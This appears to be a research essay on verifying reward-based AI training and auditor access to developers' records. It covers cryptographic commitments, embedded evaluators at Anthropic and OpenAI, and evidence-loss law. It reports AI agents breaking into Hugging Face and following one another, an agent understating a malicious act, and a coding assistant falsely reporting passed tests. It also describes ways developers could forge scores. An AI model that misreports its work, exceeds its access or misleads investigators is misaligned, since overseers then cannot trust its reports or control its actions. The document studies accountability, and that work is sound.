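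| Attestation by trusted chips | Depends on the hardware | Fast, but the verifier must trust the chip maker |
| Zero-knowledge proof of a LoRA step (Xia and colleagues) | 3–13 billion weights | 2–4 minutes per step |
| Zero-knowledge proof of a test result (Liang and colleagues) | 13 billion weights | 131 seconds per text |
| Zero-knowledge proof of a reward-model score (Liao and colleagues) | 1–8 billion weights | 50–206 seconds per score |

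### Checking training with rewards

Choi and colleagues state that their protocol does not apply to reinforcement learning. The data consists of the model's own outputs, generated during training, so the developer can't hash them beforehand to produce the seed. The memory test would probably need changing too. Training with rewards makes low-scoring outputs less probable, so a low-scoring episode that was used in training could look like one the model had never seen.

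A verifier could still check each training step in three parts: the model generates outputs, evaluators score them, and software updates the weights.

To check the first part, the verifier needs the checkpoint, the prompt and the random numbers that the software used to pick each word. Even then, a rerun may produce a different text, because two GPUs can compute slightly different probabilities. Suppose the software picks "passed" if its random number is below that word's probability, and "failed" otherwise. If the random number is 0.5001, and "passed" had a probability of 0.5003 on the developer's GPU but has 0.4999 on the verifier's, the rerun will pick "failed", and the rest of the text may differ too. The verifier can avoid this by feeding the stored output through the checkpoint and confirming that each word is the one its random number selects, or that the number was very close to the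 cutoff.

The developer should commit to the seed for these random numbers before each step. Otherwise it could generate 100 outputs, train on all of them and log only the ten that looked harmless, or keep generating until it got outputs it liked.

Scores from test programs are the easiest to check because the verifier can run the saved program again. A reward model can also be rerun if the adjudicator may see its weights. If the weights must stay secret, a proof like Liao's could replace the rerun. If each proof took 50 to 206 seconds, proving 10 million scores one after another would take 16 to 65 years, but proving a random sample of 300 would take 4 to 17 hours.

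The proof must also be tied to the right episode. Liao and colleagues tested a simpler proof, which shows only that a model computed a score correctly, and found that it remained valid after they changed the details attached to it in six different ways. A developer could exploit this by attaching an honest report's score to a false report, or by presenting a score from version 5 of a reward model as one from version 4. Their system prevents such swaps by having the verifier check hashes of the prompt and response, the reward model's weights and the numerical settings.

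A human rater's judgment cannot be rerun like a calculation. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proves that no zero-knowledge method can work for all calculations that depend on outside answers, such as a person's judgment or the result of a physical experiment, even with far more computing time. But a method does exist for every such calculation if the source digitally signs each answer. Raters would therefore need to sign their labels, and the signature should also cover what they saw on screen. An independent body should issue the signing keys, because a developer that held them could invent both the raters and their scores.

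Liu and Sharma's method should suit the third part, because it works for any self-contained procedure that turns old weights and data into new weights. Suppose the coding assistant's developer trained on scores of 8 for the false test reports but logged scores of 2. The true scores made false reports more likely. A verifier who replayed the training step from the log would get weights that had moved in a different direction, because the logged scores would make false reports less likely.

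A smaller lie would be harder to spot. If the step included 1,000 tasks and the developer changed the scores for only one, the change in the combined update might be too small to distinguish from the ordinary differences between GPUs. Hashes deposited by someone other than the developer would help. If the contractor that employed the raters had sent the adjudicator its own hashes of their labels, even one altered score would fail to match.

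### What to commit at each step

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* describes a method for training on a fixed dataset in which the developer publishes hashes of the dataset, the starting model, the settings and the final model, along with the seed that selects the data. A developer training with rewards would have to commit to more than this, and at every step, because the data and graders change during the run.

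| Part of the step | What the developer commits to | What a verifier could later check |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | Current weights, prompts, random seed, and every output with its reasoning, including discarded ones | That this model produced the outputs and none are missing |
| Environment | Environment version, and all replies from tools and outside services | That the evaluator judged what actually happened |
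| Scoring | Grader or reward-model version, its exact input, its reply and score, or the rater's signed label and reason | That the evaluator gave this score to this output |
| Final reward | The weight of each signal, any penalties, and the rule for excluding episodes | How the score became the number used in training |
| Update | Training settings, and the optimiser state and weights before and after | That these rewards led to the next checkpoint |

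The order of the deposits matters. The developer should commit to a new version of a grader before using it, to the outputs before scoring them, and to the scores before using them to update the model. If it committed to everything at the end of the training step, it could replace an embarrassing grader with a better one and calculate new scores to match.

Short records can be guessed from their hashes. A score from 1 to 10 has only ten possible hashes, so anyone could compute all ten and see which one matches. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random number to each score before hashing it and storing that number with the record.

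Some reward training is already logged in this way. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FSPO*, used an append-only ledger and file hashes in experiments on a model with 3 billion weights, but deliberately left the checkpoints out of their evidence files. A verifier could confirm that nobody had changed those files but could not rerun the updates. A verifier would also be unable to rerun the updates if a developer deposited hashes and then deleted the records.

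### A genuine label from a rater who may not have been misled

If the coding assistant's developer had done all of this, an adjudicator could establish that a rater with a particular signing key saw the code and the closing message and gave a false test report 8 points, and that this score entered the update that led to the next checkpoint. This would be strong evidence that the records are authentic, but it would not show that the rater believed the tests had passed. A rater who knew the report was false and approved it anyway would have produced the same signature and the same change in the weights.

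Liao and colleagues make the same reservation about reward models. Their proof shows that a model gave a score, but they do not claim it shows that the model is unbiased or well trained. Trusted hardware has a similar limit. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), records from such hardware might show that a developer used reinforcement learning, but verifying in practice which goals a developer trained a model to follow is still an open problem.

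A signed reason proves only what the rater wrote at the time, so the adjudicator would still need gold labels and a second rating. A proof of training would show the adjudicator that the second group of raters judged outputs the model was trained on.

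## Access for outsiders, and records that are withheld or lost

These checks can't begin until someone outside the company has the records. So far, outsiders investigating why an AI model misbehaved have worked on terms its developer agreed to. For example, in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then let three researchers investigate, two from the nonprofit evaluator METR and one from Redwood Research.

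### Six days at OpenAI

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe the terms of their access to OpenAI in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI first gave them two days at its offices, then invited them back twice, for six days in total. They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions to investigate, including one that OpenAI had asked them to add. They could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not query the main model involved. OpenAI had deactivated it and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

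Within those limits, OpenAI was generous. It supplied about 1,300 transcripts that it said were unredacted, including the agents' reasoning, and nine of its researchers answered questions in some depth. The first set of about 285 transcripts came from OpenAI's own search for signs of the intrusion, and the investigators obtained a much fuller set only after pointing out what was missing. To check whether this set was complete, they took 100 random messages that the agents had sent one another and looked for each sender's transcript. They concluded that they had transcripts from the agents that sent well over 95% of the relevant messages.

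An adjudicator could test other records for completeness in the same way, by comparing two sets made by different people or systems. Suppose the hypothetical coding assistant's developer hands over 31,000 rater labels, but the contractor's invoices show that the developer paid for 40,000. The adjudicator would know that 9,000 labels were missing.

None of the seven questions covered how the behaviour had arisen in training. An OpenAI researcher mentioned that the company had trained the agents to work with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why they took instructions from one another, but following this up was outside the agreed scope. OpenAI also redacted some information about how it had trained the main model. The investigation therefore established a lot about what the agents did but very little about whether training had rewarded them for it. According to The Decoder's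 *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that some of the agents in the attack had also been running on. The investigators found errors in the model's analysis and could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. An adjudicator with a similar volume of logs would also need AI help, but should get at least some of it from a model that the accused company did not make.

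*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) points out that the incident did not trigger mandatory reporting and that this was the only outside investigation. The investigators, who depended on OpenAI's goodwill, write that they were conscious of the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, although they stand by their conclusions. A court that could order disclosure would not depend on developers' invitations.

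### Assessors inside the companies

Both Anthropic and OpenAI have since agreed to longer arrangements. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that in October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff computers, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. The company wants evaluators to see that material and publish their evidence and conclusions.

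Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's employees may talk to the METR team as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk, except about customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. Evaluators with less access have fewer rights, and those on the lowest of three tiers need Anthropic's approval to publish.

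The exceptions are reasonable for a risk assessment, but in a dispute about selection they could cover records that outsiders need. If a company had trained its model on users' thumbs-up clicks, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, the conversations users had approved could count as customer data. Advice from the company's lawyers about whether to delete a dataset would be privileged.

OpenAI announced its own programme in November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table compares the arrangements at the two companies.

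| Assessor | What it may examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic (six people) | Internal tools and systems, much as Anthropic's risk teams use them | No customer data, privileged information or certain architecture details |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI (six people, four months) | Code, datasets, training runs with their rewards and available reasoning, and queries to intermediate checkpoints | Agreed claims, models and periods; only employees whom OpenAI has authorised |
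| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints, training episodes and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest run of training with rewards | That one run |
| Transluce at OpenAI (six weeks) | A handful of models, selected alignment evaluations, and many transcripts of past training and testing | OpenAI decides on requests for more; no publication of results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internal activity, including during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

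Apollo's assignment comes closest to the question an adjudicator would ask. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four subjects, the first being whether training gives models an incentive to subvert the methods that keep them, or their successors, aligned and under control. With the records listed in UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo could check whether episodes with hidden sabotage scored higher than honest ones, and whether later checkpoints sabotaged more often. To establish that the sabotage scored well because it misled an evaluator, Apollo would also need to know what each grader saw.

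OpenAI may withhold material from Apollo because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, but has agreed not to do so merely because the material is unfavourable. According to the announcement quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo may publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

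Transluce has a similar right, and in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* it promises to report what it asked for, which requests OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions. The unredacted findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Such reports could help an adjudicator years later. If an assessor recorded that it had examined a run's grader logs in December 2026, the developer could not plausibly claim in 2029 that the logs had never existed.

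Critics have compared these terms with OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's promise in September to give evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce itself says that its access is not comparable to that. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves the teams' members and can choose which employees they speak to. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

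A company has good reasons to screen outsiders who will work near its most valuable secrets, but it is harder to defend the company choosing which employees they may talk to. An adjudicator would want to question the engineer who first noticed that raters could not see the command log, and the company may not want to make that engineer available.

### How much access is enough

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system, while higher levels have them take less on trust and examine the whole organisation.

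| Level | What Brundage and colleagues recommend |
|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A starting point for all developers of the most capable models, equal to the best current practice |
| AAL-2 | A near-term goal for the leading companies, with more non-public information and less reliance on company statements |
| AAL-3 | A subject for research and pilots, because it is not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Also not yet feasible; auditors could rule out significant deception by the company itself |

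A developer accused of rewarding deception has an obvious motive to mislead investigators, so an adjudicator would ideally want AAL-4 but would have to manage with less. Courts routinely do this by relying on testimony under oath, penalties for lying, and rules about what to conclude when a party's documents are missing.

Brundage and colleagues say auditors should have access to training processes, governance records and staff interviews, among other things. Most research on access has concerned the model itself, and Goyal and colleagues examine how far other resources can substitute for that access. They consider three resources: access to the model's internals (ℓ), the number of queries the auditor may send (n), and the size of the auditor's own analysis program (p), which represents computing power. For each combination r = (ℓ, n, p), they train programs of several designs to perform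 an audit and record the best result, P(r). If a combination with less access but more queries gives the same P(r) as one with more access, an auditor who was refused access could ask for more queries instead.

They tried this on three tasks.

- **Unfairness.** The auditor estimated how differently a small classifier treated two groups of people. Queries and computing power mattered more than access.
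- **Manipulated evidence.** The auditor judged whether a developer had reported a classifier's real answer or substituted its answer to a different input. Access was decisive.
- **Lies.** The auditor judged whether replies from four language models, with 24 to 72 billion weights, were lies. Opening one hidden layer (an intermediate stage of the model's calculations) was crucial, while queries and computing power helped modestly. When the test included kinds of lie that the auditor had not trained on, more access did not always help, but more computing power did.

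The second task is the most relevant to a dispute in which the developer supplies the evidence, though the classifiers were tiny compared with a language model. In all three tasks, the auditor studied a finished model. Goyal and colleagues say their method could be extended to documentation and logs, but did not measure the value of either.

That omission matters because the exchange probably does not work for facts about the past. No number of queries to the released coding assistant would reveal that a rater gave its predecessor's false report 8 points. Computing power could produce new outputs from a saved checkpoint, but it could not recover the reasons raters gave at the time. The audit of the model with a hidden objective also gave weak evidence that training data were more useful to the investigators than the model's weights.

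### When a party has lost the evidence

In American federal courts, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs lost electronic evidence that a party should have kept for a lawsuit. A judge first decides whether the party had a duty to keep the information when it was lost, because it was in a lawsuit or should have expected one. The judge also decides whether the party lost the information by failing to take reasonable steps to keep it, and whether it is impossible to restore the information or get it from somewhere else.

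If the answer to all three is yes, the consequences depend on harm and intent. If the loss harmed the other side's case, the judge may order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice", such as letting the jury hear about the deletion. More severe measures are allowed only if the party intended to deprive the other side of the information. The judge may then presume that the information was unfavourable to that party, tell the jury that it may or must presume so, or decide the whole case against that party.

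The dates on which the coding assistant's developer deleted its rater labels could therefore decide the case. Suppose the customer complains in June.

| Deletion | Likely result under Rule 37(e) |
|---|---|
| In March, on a routine schedule | No sanction, unless the developer already expected a lawsuit |
| In July, because nobody switched off the schedule | Measures to repair the harm, but no presumption |
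| In July, after a manager wrote that the labels would lose the case | The judge may presume that the labels were unfavourable |

Even in the last case, the presumption would cover only what the labels contained. It might help the customer establish that false reports had scored well by misleading the raters. The customer would still have to show that the scores changed the model and that this change caused the released assistant's behaviour.

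Before 2015, some courts, including the federal appeals court in New York, allowed the presumption when a party lost information through carelessness. The committee that rewrote the rule rejected this because the lost information might have favoured either side. It also noted that a party that breaks a separate record-keeping law has not necessarily breached its duty to a particular opponent. A retention law for AI training records would therefore need its own penalties.

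Rule 37(e) binds only federal courts in civil cases. A regulator or treaty body could adopt a stricter rule, and might have good reason to if no one but the developer could have held the evidence.

### Disclosure under Europe's product-liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A person seeking compensation must first present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. Under Article 9, the court can then order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. The court must consider trade secrets and can take steps to protect them.

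If the defendant does not disclose the evidence as ordered, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the product was defective. The defendant can try to rebut the presumption, but that would be difficult without showing its records. This presumption is much easier to use than the one in Rule 37(e) because the claimant does not have to prove that the defendant meant to hide anything.

But Article 9 covers only evidence that the defendant still has, so a developer that deleted its labels before the claim has probably not failed to disclose them. The claimant could instead use another part of Article 10, which applies when technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult. In such cases, if the claimant shows that a defect, a causal link, or both are likely, the court must presume them. A customer might meet that test by showing that the assistant falsely reported success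 in hundreds of trials, even if nobody could explain why.

A ruling of this kind would not be a finding about the model's selection history, because a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, whatever caused the fault. The directive covers only certain kinds of harm to individuals, such as injury, damage to property, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. It might help a hobbyist whose family photographs the assistant destroyed after falsely reporting that it had backed them up, but not a company that lost a week's work.

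### The book datasets that OpenAI deleted

A copyright dispute in New York has already raised the question of what to do about deleted training data. OpenAI's 2020 paper on the language model GPT-3 listed two collections, Books1 and Books2, which together contained 67 billion tokens and made up 16% of the training mix. Authors who sued OpenAI in 2023 allege that the books came from Library Genesis, a website that distributes pirated copies. OpenAI told the court that it stopped using the collections in late 2021 and deleted them in mid-2022 because they were no longer in use.

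The authors suing OpenAI wanted to know its real reason for deleting the files. The reason matters to damages, because American law allows up to $150,000 for each work infringed wilfully, compared with $30,000 otherwise. It could also matter under Rule 37(e), although OpenAI deleted the files about a year before the first authors sued. The authors would have to show that OpenAI already expected litigation in 2022 and wanted to keep the files from them.

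OpenAI later argued that its reasons for the deletion were privileged because lawyers had been involved. In November 2025 the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, ordered it to hand over internal messages about the deletion, including some from Slack, and to make its in-house lawyers available for questioning. Wang reasoned that OpenAI could not say it deleted the collections because they were unused and then claim that its reason was privileged. OpenAI disagreed and said it would appeal. The order settled only what the authors could see and left open whether OpenAI had deleted the collections to avoid liability.

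The authors had advantages that someone looking for rater labels would lack. OpenAI had named the collections in a published paper, so their existence was public knowledge, and other copies of the books were available for comparison. A deleted file of rater labels may have no other copy, and outsiders may never learn that it existed. With even a bare list of the files used in training, including their hashes and deletion dates, an adjudicator would at least know what was missing.

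The case is also relevant to the complaint about Slack, because an embedded assessor with access to every surviving training file, but not to employees' messages, could have found that the books were gone without learning why.

### Incentives to delete, and incentives not to record

If no law requires a developer to keep its training records, its safest course is to delete them before anyone complains. The obvious remedy is to presume that missing records would have counted against the developer, but that could lead developers not to make the records in the first place.

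Suppose, for example, that a developer thinks there is a 10% chance of a dispute, with a penalty of $100 million if it loses. It would lose 20% of such disputes if its records survived, but only 5% if there were no records, because the accuser could rarely prove anything. Its expected penalty is therefore $2 million if it keeps the records and $500,000 if it deletes them. If the adjudicator instead presumes that deleted records were unfavourable, and the developer loses 60% of disputes in which it deleted them, the expected penalty for deletion rises to $6 million, so keeping the records is better. But the developer could still reduce its expected penalty to $500,000 by never asking raters for their reasons, never recording their confidence, and never paying experts to check their scores.

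This would be a serious loss because the checks that produce the most incriminating evidence also improve training. A developer that has experts re-score 10,000 outputs might find 1,200 falsehoods that its raters had rewarded, and could then correct the scores. If it skipped the check, it would train its model on all 1,200 falsehoods and have nothing to disclose.

The temptation to keep fewer records has limits, because developers need records to find their own mistakes. OpenAI used them to trace the source of its models' references to goblins, and Anthropic compared checkpoints to assess a training bug. A company that recorded nothing would save on penalties but would find it harder to build a good model. Training can proceed without written reasons and expert checks, so these are more likely to be dropped than scores and logs.

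An adjudicator could reduce the problem by applying the presumption to a fixed list of records that every developer must create. Failing to create a record would then have the same consequence as deleting it. The list would have to be short enough for developers to follow. For checks beyond the list, it would probably be better to protect developers from penalties for what they find. In American aviation, a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty. Similarly, a developer that found rewarded falsehoods, corrected the scores and kept the evidence could face a lower penalty, or none, for those errors. The protection should not cover a developer that found the errors and continued training on them.

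The presumption should also be limited to what the missing record could have shown. If a developer lost its raters' reasons for their scores but kept everything else, the adjudicator might presume that the raters gave high scores because of the false impression. It would have no reason to presume that the released model descended from the affected checkpoint, because the surviving records could show whether it did.

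### Protective orders and sealed deposits

Developers will resist keeping and disclosing these records unless they can trust an adjudicator to protect them. In American courts, the usual safeguard is a protective order, which limits who may see the evidence and what they may do with it. A judge can restrict trade secrets to the other side's lawyers and independent experts. In the lawsuit that authors brought against it, OpenAI agreed to let their representatives inspect training data in a secure room, on a computer with no internet connection. A protective order could also have let Redwood Research see the computing figures that OpenAI withheld during Redwood's review of the accidentally graded reasoning.

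A court can protect people whose data are in the records. In the same litigation, newspapers suing OpenAI sought 20 million ChatGPT conversations, and in January 2026 District Judge Sidney Stein upheld an order to produce them with identifying details removed. A similar order could cover raters' comments.

Inspecting records on the developer's own machines carries risks, even under careful rules. In November 2024, lawyers for the New York Times and the Daily News told the court that OpenAI engineers had erased search results from a machine set up for inspecting training data. The newspapers' team had spent more than 150 hours on the search. OpenAI recovered much of the data but not the original folder structure and file names, so the lawyers could no longer use it to trace the newspapers' articles. The lawyers said they had no reason to believe the deletion was deliberate, and OpenAI blamed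 a change to the machine's settings that the lawyers had requested.

Depositing the records with a third party would avoid this and protect them before any dispute began. Software companies already leave source code with custodians, who release it to a customer if the supplier goes out of business. An AI developer could send encrypted copies of its labels, grader code and episode logs to a custodian at the end of each training stage. It could split the decryption key into three parts, keep one, and give the others to the custodian and the adjudicator. Any two parts would open the files, so the custodian could not read them alone, and the developer could not prevent the custodian and the adjudicator from opening them together.

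The custodian would have to check what it received, because a file of random characters looks the same as an encrypted log, and a developer might discover only years later that its deposit was unreadable. With the developer's help, the custodian could decrypt 100 randomly chosen episodes from each deposit, confirm that they were complete, and compare them with hashes deposited during training. For checkpoints, the custodian might hold only the hashes and leave the weights with the developer.

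*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that arrangements for testing proprietary models must protect the evaluator's confidential information as well as the developer's, and considers cryptographic and hardware methods for doing so. If the developer can see which episodes an investigator opens, it learns what the investigator suspects and can prepare an explanation. An investigator could search a deposited copy without the developer watching.

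Brundage and colleagues suggest two further ways to handle material too sensitive to share widely. A few members of the audit team could read it on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement, or an AI system could summarise or analyse it for the auditors. The second option calls for caution, because one of Wijk and colleagues' AI agents described an openly malicious act so mildly that its account was substantially misleading. An adjudicator relying on such a summary should be able to send someone to read the original.
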